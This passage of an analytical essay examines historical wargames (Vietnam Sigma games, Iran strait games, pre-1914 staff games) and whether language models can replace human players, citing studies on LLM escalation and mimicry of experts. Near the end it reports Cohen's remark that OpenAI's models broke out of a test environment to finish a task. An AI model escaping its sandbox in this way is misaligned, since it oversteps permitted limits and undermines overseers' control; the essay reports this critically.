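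How much credit the method deserves is less clear. Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the Hoover discussion, thinks the umpires mostly "hunched in the correct direction" and that another hundred runs might have ended very differently. But the main result held up when the players, scenario and rules changed over several years, which is better evidence than most famous games provide.

### What the critics said

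LeMay "furiously charged" that the April game had been rigged. Schneider and Ganz report that LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, all attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the games did not give "sufficient weight to airpower". McNamara thought they emphasized human emotions too much and rational calculations of damage too little.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, heard two more objections to the game. In the *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)*, written to Secretary of State Dean Rusk at the end of May 1964, he asked why the government was considering an air campaign when a recent game had shown that it would not work. He found the replies so far, that the game was "crudely played" and that 60 days was too short for bombing to take effect, "not wholly satisfactory".

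The objection about the 60 days was reasonable at the time, though three years of bombing later refuted it. McNamara's objection was weaker because the question was how much punishment Hanoi would accept, and an estimate of damage to its factories can't show that.

LeMay had a better case than the charge of rigging suggests. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover panel that the Sigma games mostly tested gradual bombing, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit North Vietnam hard and at once. Moyar thinks heavy bombing in 1972 got Hanoi to agree to peace. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work on the war, told the same panel that bombing had made the North Vietnamese more determined to fight. The games can't settle this dispute because they hardly tested LeMay's plan, but they did test gradual bombing, which was the plan President Johnson chose.

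### Where the warnings went

Ball's letter shows that he, at least, took the April game seriously. He included it in a list of questions for a planning conference in Honolulu and claimed that he and a colleague had "considerably slowed down" the plan to enlarge the war. The game may have contributed to that delay, though it was one of many arguments on the list.

It is uncertain whether the president saw the results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara. For *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Kempster (1985) interviewed Robert Johnson, a State Department official who had led a study of Rostow's idea in 1964. Johnson believed the president had probably read the findings.

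The 1965 game came too late. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* records that officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and their civilian counterparts played it from 26 to 30 July. President Johnson announced a large increase in troops on 28 July, during the game. The organizers had planned to brief senior officials for a few hours, but the officials gave them 30 minutes. The game's director complained about this in three paragraphs of the final report. Senior officials played again in September 1966, as the *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* records, but by then they were looking for ways to end the war.

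### Iran and the strait

For years the Pentagon also played games about a war with Iran. Participants told the New York Times, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), that players repeatedly concluded Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz if the United States launched a major attack. Dennis Ross, a senior official under President Obama, said that the players had looked at the strait first "every single time". Two civilian oil exercises had left out a closure of the strait.

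The war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within days Iran was attacking tankers, and shipping stopped. Iran still controlled the strait in early June and was using it as leverage in negotiations.

The warning correctly predicted the closure but apparently not the main weapons Iran would use. Pentagon planners thought Iran would fill the strait with mines, but it laid fewer than expected and relied mainly on cheap drones and missiles fired from the shore.

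This error affected expectations about when Iran would close the strait, as well as the choice of defences. A minefield stops every ship, including Iran's own tankers, so Secretary of State Marco Rubio could say in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. Missiles and drones let Iran choose its targets, and its own oil kept moving for weeks, until an American blockade in April. According to Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, Iran also let selected ships through and charged some of them tolls in Chinese currency. American experts had mostly expected Iran to close the strait only as a last resort, but being able to close it selectively gave Iran less reason to wait.

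Ewers and Tabatabai list other mistakes by American experts. Iran's allied militias did less than the experts expected. Iran fired on all six Gulf Arab states on the first day, although experts had thought it would spare countries that stayed out of the war, such as Oman. These were general assumptions among experts, and it isn't clear how many of the games included them.

The forecast had seemed to fail in June 2025, when American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites and the strait stayed open. Goldenberg (2026), in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario*, explains why this fits the games. The Iranian side usually held back in limited clashes to avoid a full war with the United States, but stopped doing so once the United States had joined in and the regime thought its survival was at stake. Unlike the 2025 strikes, those of 2026 aimed to bring down the government.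 Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who ran or played in several such games, gave the same reason for the closure: "We were going for regime change."

If Goldenberg remembers the games correctly, they produced a conditional forecast that events then tested both when the condition was met and when it was not, which is rare. But a leader who had heard only that "Iran closes the strait if we attack" could easily have taken June 2025 as proof that the gamers were exaggerating the danger. Ewers and Tabatabai suspect that the administration expected the new war to go much like the earlier one.

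White House spokesperson Olivia Wales said that the administration was "prepared for any action" by Iran and that President Trump had known Iran would try to stop shipping. She pointed to the destruction of numerous mines and more than 40 mine-laying vessels. If that is accurate, the armed forces may have acted on the warning but prepared for the wrong weapon. Those attacks may also be one reason Iran laid so few mines. But the White House has not published its plans, so outsiders can't check how much it prepared. In March, Trump said that nobody had briefed him that Iran might attack the Gulf states.

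The evidence about the games themselves is also weak. All of these participants spoke after the strait had closed, and none quotes a report written before the war. Ross and Goldenberg both served under Obama. People who have played many games tend to remember the ones that came true. The accounts also don't fully agree. Goldenberg says it was common wisdom that Iran would hit oil facilities and American bases across the region, while Ewers and Tabatabai say nobody expected attacks of such speed and intensity.

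The best evidence of the mistake from before the war comes from a Senate hearing in June 2025. Admiral Brad Cooper, who was about to take over Central Command, answered questions about the strait by discussing mines and minesweeping. He did not mention drones, and indicated that the military could deal with a closure in "weeks and months".

### Three games before 1914

People who use a game may use the wrong part of it. James Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* compares a British, a German and a Russian game from the decade before the First World War.

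In 1905 Major General James Grierson, the British Army's director of military operations, used a wargame to test whether Britain could get an army to Belgium in time to help against a German invasion. Britain had no serious plan for this yet. Grierson's scenario assumed that French fortresses had stopped the first German attack, and that Germany would go through Belgium only some months into the war, with about seven corps. The British needed at least three weeks to arrive. Over nine turns, the Germans marched south of the river Meuse towards France until British and Belgian troops attacked their flank and took the town of Ciney. The game's director ruled that they could not have held the town, but that the attack would have thrown German supplies into chaos.

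The game helped to start serious planning. William Robertson, who had played the Germans, concluded that British troops would have to come quickly and in strength. Some later writers credit the game with much more. The British *Wargaming Handbook* claims that it allowed Britain to anticipate Germany's plan. But Halstead points out that the scenario specified the German march through Belgium, so the players did not discover it. Halstead also finds no direct link between the game and the new mobilization plans of 1910.

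Some of the lessons British planners took from the game were wrong. They came to believe that Germany would wait months before entering Belgium and would stay mostly south of the Meuse. Both ideas came from Grierson's scenario rather than from anything the players did, and the army took years to discard them. In 1914 the Germans entered Belgium in the first week of the war.

Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff, tested a much more developed idea that same year. In the game, he commanded a huge German right wing that swept through Belgium and crossed the Seine west of Paris. Senior staff officers prepared four French counterattacks and played three of them. After an interim review, they changed the French plans and played again. This was a fairly serious test, although the historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen left out the French response he feared most.

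Schlieffen was also testing the plan for a war against France alone, because Russia was still recovering from its defeat by Japan. In 1914 his successor, Moltke, used the same sweep while also fighting Russia. The 1905 games therefore gave little reason to trust the plan in a war on two fronts.

The Russian General Staff's game at Kiev in April 1914 had a different purpose, which was to win over the many senior officers who objected to the staff's war plan. The staff had already decided to send most of the army against Austria-Hungary and a smaller force against Germany, and it had moved one of the most prominent objectors, General Nikolai Kliuev, to a command in the Caucasus. An earlier attempt at a large game had failed when Grand Duke Nicholas asked the Tsar to cancel it, because he didn't want generals to undergo "examinations".

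In the Kiev war game, the plan nearly failed in the north. A German attack pushed Russia's First Army "to the brink of defeat", and the Second Army was too far away to help. The Russians recovered only after a British army landed in France and the Germans withdrew three corps to meet it. In the south, the Russians surrounded the Austrians as planned. The directors declared the plan sound and drew few other lessons.

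The Russian staff's war game showed that the two northern armies might be unable to support each other. Halstead rejects the popular account that it predicted Russia's disaster in East Prussia in August 1914 and that the generals ignored it, because the game began with a German attack and ended with the Russians successfully starting their own invasion. A staff looking for weaknesses would have replayed the game without the British landing, but the Russian staff wanted an endorsement, which they already had from the first run.

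### Which explanation fits?

Timing clearly explains what happened to the Sigma game of July 1965. It explains the 1964 games less well, since the first took place almost a year before sustained bombing began. At the end of May 1964, Ball was still convinced that the president was "by no means tied" to a plan of escalation. Being early isn't always enough, either, since Grierson's game was early and the lack of a real plan may have made it easier for its assumptions to spread.

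Commitment to a settled plan explains the Kiev case well. In Washington, the pressure to act came mostly from the president's advisers. When Johnson set up a group in November 1964 to prepare options against North Vietnam, its task was to recommend how to act, and officials had largely stopped discussing whether to act.

The players in the September game were about as senior as possible, so low rank is unlikely to explain why its warning was not acted on. Bundy sat through the game and thought the results too pessimistic. The president did not play, and neither game seems to have changed the minds of the officials he relied on most. The people who best remember the Iran games had left government by 2026, so the officials still there may not have known the lessons.

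Distrust of wargaming can't have been the main reason officials didn't act on the games' warnings in 1964, because warnings from other methods didn't change the policy either. Robert Johnson's group studied the bombing plan in February and March and concluded that it would probably fail. An intelligence panel reached a similar view in November. Some officials may sincerely have thought the games were crude, but better games would probably not have persuaded them.

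The remaining explanation, that nobody wanted the conclusion, is partly right. But the Navy must have disliked the conclusion that its main war plan would get its battleships sunk, and it still changed the plan. One difference is that the Navy had an alternative, since it could advance across the Pacific in steps and still aim to defeat Japan. Robert Johnson, by contrast, admitted that his group could suggest no strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. He later said that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative".

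The Sigma games also did not address the president's main reason for fighting. Moyar argues that Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought leaving would be worse, because the rest of Southeast Asia might then fall to communism. According to Schneider, most of the games assumed that the region would fall. Someone who believed this could accept everything the games showed about bombing and still go to war. In June 1964 the CIA's senior analysts doubted that the region would fall quickly, so a game about withdrawal might have been more useful than another about air strikes.

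Some of the planning may have been meant to relieve pressure for action rather than to inform anyone. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pushed the president to act. Schneider suspects that the games served a similar purpose, which would explain why the government kept paying for results it didn't use. That is plausible, but Bundy was describing the planning in general, not the games specifically.

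### What AI players might change

All of these games had human players, so what they imply for AI-run games is inference.

AI should help most with timing. Each Sigma game took nearly 1,000 hours to design and run. A staff that could play one in a few days could have had results well before the president's decision in July 1965. The staff could also have answered some of the critics by playing out LeMay's heavy bombing, a two-year campaign and a withdrawal. That would have met LeMay's complaint that nobody had tried his plan, though he might still have called the results rigged.

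The speed of AI simulations would do little to change a plan that leaders had already settled on, and AI players might worsen the problem of who plays. If no officials take part, none of them will spend three days watching a plan fail. The September game suggests that this experience changes fewer minds than wargamers hope, but Ball could at least tell Rusk that Bundy and General Maxwell Taylor had been in the April game. With no such witnesses to a language model's game, leaders can blame the machine for a result they dislike, or be too impressed by the thousands of runs behind one they like.

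As with single rulings, the greatest danger is probably that a leader who dislikes the result will have the game rerun until it produces one they like. This is slow and embarrassing with human players. The Pentagon ran its two 1964 games five months apart, and the second produced the same unwelcome result. The same staff could try ten versions in an afternoon with AI players.

Suppose a bad plan wins 20 percent of its games and a good plan wins 80 percent. A win in a single game is then four times as likely if the plan is good. Now suppose the staff plays up to ten times, stops at the first win and reports only that game. The bad plan will produce a win 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the good plan will almost always produce one. A reported win is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the plan is good, so the leader can learn almost nothing from it about the plan's quality.

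This can happen without anyone cheating. After each Blue defeat, someone can find a real fault in the game, such as a crude rule or a time limit that was too short, and ask for a fix. Critics of the Sigma games found several such faults. If the staff corrects faults only when Blue loses, it will eventually produce a game that Blue wins, even if each change is justified.

Reruns can also be the best answer to Schneider's worry that the Sigma umpires were lucky. A hundred more games would have shown how often bombing failed, if the staff had reported all of them.

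## Whether language models can stand in for human players

A hundred more Sigma games would have needed a hundred more teams of busy officials. If language models could have taken the officials' place, the Joint Staff might have run the games in a few days, but the results would have been useful only if the models made decisions much as the officials did.

The argument for using models in place of people has three premises:

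- Models make choices close enough to those of human players.
- Analysts know how the two still differ and can allow for it.
- Runs are so cheap that a large number of them makes up for the remaining error.

The argument for using language models as players starts from a shortage of human ones. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of a typical analytical game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Good players are overbooked, and Russians or Chinese with government connections are almost impossible to get. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross propose training models to play in their place. They hope that cheaper games will bring academics, civil servants and "concerned citizens" into debates about strategy. Tadross worked for the company Scale AI, so he had a commercial interest in the idea.

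Their proposal needs fewer than the three premises required for a game with no human players, because it would keep people on at least one side. A model playing Russia then only has to be better than the person who would otherwise play it, who is often an American consultant.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to 214 national security experts and three language models. The experts had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and played in 48 teams. In the game, a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels confronts an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Each team advises the president, whose priorities are, in order, protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation.

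In the first move, a team recommends a response and sets the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The designers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has caused casualties among the militia. China then either escalates or tries to keep the status quo, again at random. The two moves offer 21 possible actions in total.

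The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, a single model wrote the conversation of a whole six-person team and then the team's decisions. Each set-up had 80 games. The table shows two of the measures Lamparth and colleagues used.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Chance of aggression in move two after a calm move one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 65% |
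| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, but GPT-4 came closest to them in how often it stayed calm after a calm start. The percentages have a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and somewhat more for the experts, so the gap between GPT-4 and the experts could be due to chance.

A "match" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human and 80 simulated teams, the difference on an action that half the teams choose must exceed about 1.96 × √(0.25/48 + 0.25/80), or 18 percentage points, to be significant. A model could therefore choose such an action in 65 percent of games, compared with 50 percent for the experts, and still count as a match. The count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the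 two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels, an action that matters more than most of the other 20.

In the first move, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon pick targets. In the second move, all three chose to increase domestic defence production more often than the experts did. The models also differed from one another. GPT-3.5 tended to call up reserves or start a draft, GPT-4 to gather domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o to send special forces or run clandestine operations.

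Like the 214 experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to China's posture but not detectably to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. A researcher who only wanted to know which of these three factors mattered could therefore have used either model instead of the experts and got the same answer.

The conversations were much less convincing. Simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when they were instructed to discuss their way to an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". The players' backgrounds also made no significant difference to what a team did, even when the researchers described every member as a strict pacifist or every member as an aggressive sociopath. This is probably the most damaging result, since sponsors choose human players largely for who they are.

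All three models are long out of date. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce better discussions, and the discussions did improve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But among these three, the better models' choices were no closer to the experts' choices.

### Newer models and business students

Nobody seems to have repeated the Taiwan game with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six newer models with MBA students in four crisis games. One game was about the Middle East, one about the Arctic, one about the United States, China and Taiwan, and one about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. All the games except the wildfire one had a second round.

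The table shows how often each model chose exactly the same action as the students. There were 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 percent of the time. Four of the models clearly beat that rate in the first round, but none did in the second.

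Solopova and colleagues may be right that the drop is a sign that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated, but the study's design could explain much of it. The wildfire game, where agreement was highest, had no second round, so it raised only the first-round average. The students also heard and discussed the first-round results before they chose again. Under the prompt in the paper's appendix, a model gives its choices for both rounds, and for every government in the game, in a single answer. If all the runs worked this way, the models had no results to react to and had access to every side's plans.

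The study also doesn't show how often two groups of people would have agreed with each other, since the number of decisions suggests that only one group of students played each role. If two groups would have agreed about 50 percent of the time, Gemini and Claude matched the students in the first round as well as another group of students would have. There is a hint of this in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.41 among the six models and fell only to 0.39 when the researchers added the students, so the students did not differ from the models much more than the models differed from each other.

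The reasons the models gave may be a bigger problem for anyone who wants an AI opponent. About a third of their explanations focused mainly on stability and avoiding escalation, and few relied on openly adversarial reasoning. Solopova and colleagues did not analyse the students' reasons in the same way, so the students may have sounded just as cooperative. The students were also not officials, so even a perfect match with them would be weak evidence that the models would act like a real cabinet.

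Other recent experiments have no human players for comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models bargained over Greenland, names a matched human game as the strongest next test, ideally with policy students or experts given the same eight actions and the same role descriptions.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

There is much more research on whether models can reproduce people's answers in surveys and experiments, and readers have drawn different conclusions from it. CSIS cites studies in which artificial data mirrored the answers of many different groups. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which models imitated survey answers by demographic group "with some success", and other work in which models deviated significantly from people in psychological tests. Solopova and colleagues describe the simulation of people in surveys as limited.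 *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites another paper's warning that models used in place of participants can "misportray and flatten identity groups", making their members seem more alike than they are.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. If 60 of 100 officers would fire on an approaching boat, a model that cannot tell which ones could still match the group's split exactly by predicting "fire" for a random 60. It would be right about only 52 percent of individual officers on average (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that predicted "fire" for all 100 would be right about 60 percent of them, but it would show a group in which nobody objects.

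Researchers who want to know how officers in general react to a threat need models to choose each response as often as officers do. A game about a particular president or general requires a model to imitate that individual, and the experiment with simulated pacifists and sociopaths suggests that the models of 2024 could not imitate even extreme characters. Matlin lists "role collapse" among the failures to expect from models in open-ended games.

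Surveys of the public are also a relatively easy test, because a model's training text contains a great deal about how ordinary voters answer common questions. There are far fewer national security advisers, and they are rarely surveyed about when they would start a war.

### Correcting for the differences

A model that differs from people could still be useful if it always differed in the same way. If experts fire in 20 percent of games and a model fires in 35 percent, an analyst could subtract 15 percentage points from the model's rate.

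Some evidence suggests that models have stable habits. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when doing so ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne found striking parallels when a later generation of models played leaders in nuclear crises. An analyst might therefore be able to learn a model family's habits and expect them to last for a while.

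But the analyst needs to know how the model differs from people, and this seems to vary from case to case. Agreement with the students depended on the scenario and was lowest in the Arctic game. In the Taiwan game, three models from one company had different tendencies. Reducing one difference could also increase another. When Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate a longer conversation before deciding, the decisions became about as aggressive as the experts', but the simulated teams also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the experts.

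A more basic difficulty is that measuring the gap in a given crisis requires having people play it, which already gives the staff the human result. The correction is therefore useful only if it carries over to a game that people have not played. A staff could test this by measuring the gap in nine crises, predicting the human result in a tenth, and then having people play the tenth. Neither of these comparisons included such a test.

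### A thousand games, one player

A model's habits bias every run in the same way, so extra runs won't remove that bias. Playing one model 1,000 times also doesn't supply the separate experiences and temperaments that 1,000 officers would bring to a game, because all the simulated players have the same training.

Statisticians have a standard formula for samples whose members resemble each other. If *r* is the correlation between any two runs, *n* runs carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten runs carry about as much information as five independent players, 1,000 runs carry as much as 9.9, and no number of runs carries more than ten would. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that different models' quirks would cancel out given enough of them.

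Repetition is still useful. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers can cheaply repeat a conflict under many conditions and compare what the models write in private with what they tell each other. But it states that such experiments "cannot replace" experiments with people or surveys of experts. Turn Zero argues that thousands of AI runs before a game change what the human game is for. A staff could use the runs to find the two or three decisions that the outcome seems to depend on, then spend its money on having experienced people make them.

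Running a simulation many times might also help, even if models don't resemble the usual players. Green's role-players were mostly students, yet the most common decision among ten or more groups was usually the one made in the actual dispute. Models could play all ten groups in minutes. Testing whether their forecasts are as good would require disputes that ended after the models were trained, since a model may have read about earlier ones.

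### Is an all-AI game a category error?

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, raise a different objection, which higher agreement scores would not answer. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a method for studying human judgment under pressure, and that its data are what people decided, how and why. "Large language models playing wargames provide data on large language models," they write. In their view, people who expect more from such games have mistaken wargaming for a search for the best strategy.

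Panda and Reddie are mainly concerned with nuclear war. No two states have fought one, so how people behave in wargames is some of the only evidence available, and replacing those people with language models removes it.

Wargames with human players are most convincing about how and why people make decisions. In a debrief, players can explain which intelligence report they ignored, or who talked them out of a strike. A model will also produce an explanation if asked, but there is little reason to think it describes how a person would have reached the decision, and it may not describe how the model reached it either.

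But "category error" seems too strong, because nearly every player in a wargame stands in for someone else. Friedman complained that the Americans who played Japan at Newport played like Americans. Their games were still evidence about Japan to the extent that Americans and Japanese made similar decisions, and how closely a model's decisions resemble those of human experts is also partly an empirical question. If a model predicted what experts would do in dozens of crises absent from its training data, including where they would disagree, its games would be evidence about experts. No current comparison comes close to showing this, so Panda and Reddie's practical advice holds even if "category error" is too strong.

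Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might misjudge leaders. Classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie admit that this is only a plausible explanation. It doesn't fit easily with the cooperative tone that Solopova and colleagues found, though their games weren't about nuclear weapons and the models chose from a list of actions. If the explanation is right, models from different companies will share the bias, because they learned from much the same texts.

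Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will "ever" conduct an argument-based matrix game the way an expert does. One reason is that people hold grudges against the facilitator, like some players more than others, and forget things. Another is that a model draws on far more information than even a well-informed official, which Cohen considers a disadvantage. Cohen also questions whether models can be trusted, since one that breaks out of its test environment to finish a task, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident, may not keep a game's secrets or play in the spirit of the exercise.

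Cohen's point about forgetting is a good one. A designer can give a model a short briefing but can't easily make it forget the history of every earlier crisis, which the real official may never have read or may misremember. Grudges are less of an obstacle in principle because a designer can write one into the role, though the pacifists and sociopaths show that this may have no effect. The worries about secrecy and rule-breaking are about how current models behave, which could change. Cohen therefore gives good reasons to doubt that today's models can stand in for human players, but not much support for extending that doubt to all future models.

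### A strong opponent and a lifelike one

*Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of language models in open-ended wargames, argues that models will match and eventually surpass human experts in strategic skill. This doesn't contradict Cohen, because playing well and playing like a particular person are different abilities. If models become better strategists than any general, they will play less like generals unless someone trains them to make the mistakes a general would.

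In the Marine Corps University game of 2022, the Russian players held back most of their missiles, the same bad choice the real Russia made. A stronger player would probably have used far more firepower on the first day, which would have given the opposing side a harder game but a less accurate forecast.

A strong opponent is useful when a staff wants to find weaknesses in its plan, even if the real enemy would play differently. Van Riper's speedboats revealed a weakness in the American fleet's defences, and it didn't matter much whether an Iranian admiral would have thought of them. But when a staff wants to know what the enemy is likely to do, a brilliant Red player can lead it to prepare for the wrong attack.

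Language models may not be the best choice for a strong opponent either. According to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026), a German research project simulated battles between fleets of uncrewed vessels, and tactics written by language models usually lost to those of specialised AI agents. The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, which Harper reported, should show how well its game-theory opponent fights, but not whether it fights as any particular person or force would.

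The most detailed recent trial of a model playing a particular country comes from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and military representatives from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT, as Russia, sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged video that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés then split over whether to keep pushing or hold back.

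The model was a useful opponent, and the attachés recognised its mix of legal claims, deniable actions and pressure short of war as Russian. Four outside specialists on Russia were less convinced, and one observed that being logical and measured isn't always associated with the Kremlin. The model never made a nuclear threat or contacted another head of state directly. It raised the pressure step by step, whereas the specialists see Russia as swinging between restraint and sharp overreaction. The government it portrayed also worked too smoothly, with no corruption, supply problems or false reports to superiors. Participants sometimes felt that the pressure would have come whatever NATO did, which is a serious fault in a wargame.

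Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions. The prompt penalised escalation and gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, but contained no profile of Putin and left out military intelligence. The trial therefore can't show whether the model was unable to play Putin or hadn't been told how. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment suggests that a profile might not have helped models of roughly that generation.

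The specialists were judging whether the behaviour looked Russian, not whether Russia would have done it. Most Russia experts expected a quick Russian victory in Ukraine in 2022, so a model that matched their expectations could have been wrong too. No human Red team played the same crisis for comparison. Wolfe acknowledges that checking the accuracy of an AI adversary is inherently difficult.

### Helping human players

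NATO has found models more useful alongside human players than in place of them. The critical failures in the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's 2025 experiment came when AI played alone. The failures are evidence about whether models can follow a game's procedures, but the centre doesn't report comparing the models' decisions with those of officers in the same scenario. The experiment's designer, Dr Andras, concluded that AI can give designers and facilitators meaningful help "when properly structured".

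Language models already write well enough for much of the work in a wargame. In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld and colleagues had wargaming experts compare texts written by people and by a language model for different stages of a game. The model matched or beat the human writers on every task that allowed a comparison. Johns Hopkins APL tested whether a model could do the analyst's job of writing a plan for how ships and aircraft should behave, running the plan in a military simulation and using the results to improve it. The laboratory's answer was "a resounding yes". Panda and Reddie accept most such uses, including drafting scenarios, anticipating players' requests for information and sorting through hundreds of pages of notes after a game, because none of them requires a model to imitate human judgment.

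However, well-written text can still be wrong. In the Arctic game, the AI justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing the 1974 convention on safety at sea, which sounded plausible until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Both errors got past a gamemaster who was checking for obvious mistakes.

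An AI assistant can also change what a game measures. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports early findings that players with an AI assistant achieved significantly better campaign results, and that a model tailored to mountain warfare gave better advice than a general one. But when a commander follows a chatbot's advice, the game measures their combined judgment. That is the right thing to study if commanders will have the same chatbot in war, but otherwise the game doesn't show how they would decide without it.

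## Whether results survive a change of wording, goal or setting

A language model may decide much as an officer would under one briefing, but differently when someone rewrites the briefing. A wargame finding is robust if it holds when the designers change details of the set-up that have no counterpart in a real crisis. For example, a finding about blockades should not depend on whether the briefing said "ships" or "vessels", or on whether the players chose from a printed list of 27 options, since a president would have no such list.

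Other changes ought to alter the result, because they would matter in a real crisis. League and Dawson ran some Napoleonic games in which the AI player always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. That result was stable, but apparently only because the model was reproducing what happened historically.

The game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* gave more encouraging results, because they shifted in ways that theories of international relations predict. In each round, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. When two players did not know how many rounds there would be, 65 percent of games ended in war. From that baseline, the share rose to 81 percent with three players, and to 100 percent when two players knew that the tenth round would be the last. It fell to 42.5 percent when two players could exchange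 public messages.

Even here, it is hard to tell whether the models responded to the situation or to the words describing it. Players could read each other's messages only from the second round on, but nearly all the wars in the two-player games with an unknown end began in the first round, whether or not messages were allowed. The drop must therefore have come from telling the models they could send messages, not from what the messages said. The models may have reasoned that a rival they could talk to was less dangerous, or the mention of messages may have made peaceful answers more likely.

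### From rare strikes to 95 percent of games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) largely started the debate about whether language models are too quick to escalate. In it, models ran eight fictional countries for 14 days. Each country could send messages and take up to three actions a day from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, even when no country had attacked another before the game began. Nuclear strikes were rare, except from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

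However, whether nuclear strikes were rare depends on how you count them. In the scenario with no initial attack, they made up only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but the eight countries it controlled took so many actions that this averaged 1.2 strikes per game.

The escalation score that Rivera and colleagues used has a similar problem. It gives 4 points for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. In the same scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.8 without ever using violence, while Llama 2 scored 4.4 despite averaging about six violent acts per game.

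Kenneth Payne's games, published two years later in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models into a nuclear crisis with a single opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army.

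On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do and then chooses what it will actually do. Both players' choices take effect at the same time. The models see 30 options described in words. Payne also gives each option a number, hidden from the models, for use in the rules and the analysis.

| Options | Hidden values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
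| Concessions (8) | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, symbolic restraint |
| Return to the starting line (1) | 0 | |
| Pressure and conventional war (11) | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals and threats (4) | 125 to 350 | Moving weapons forward, a test explosion |
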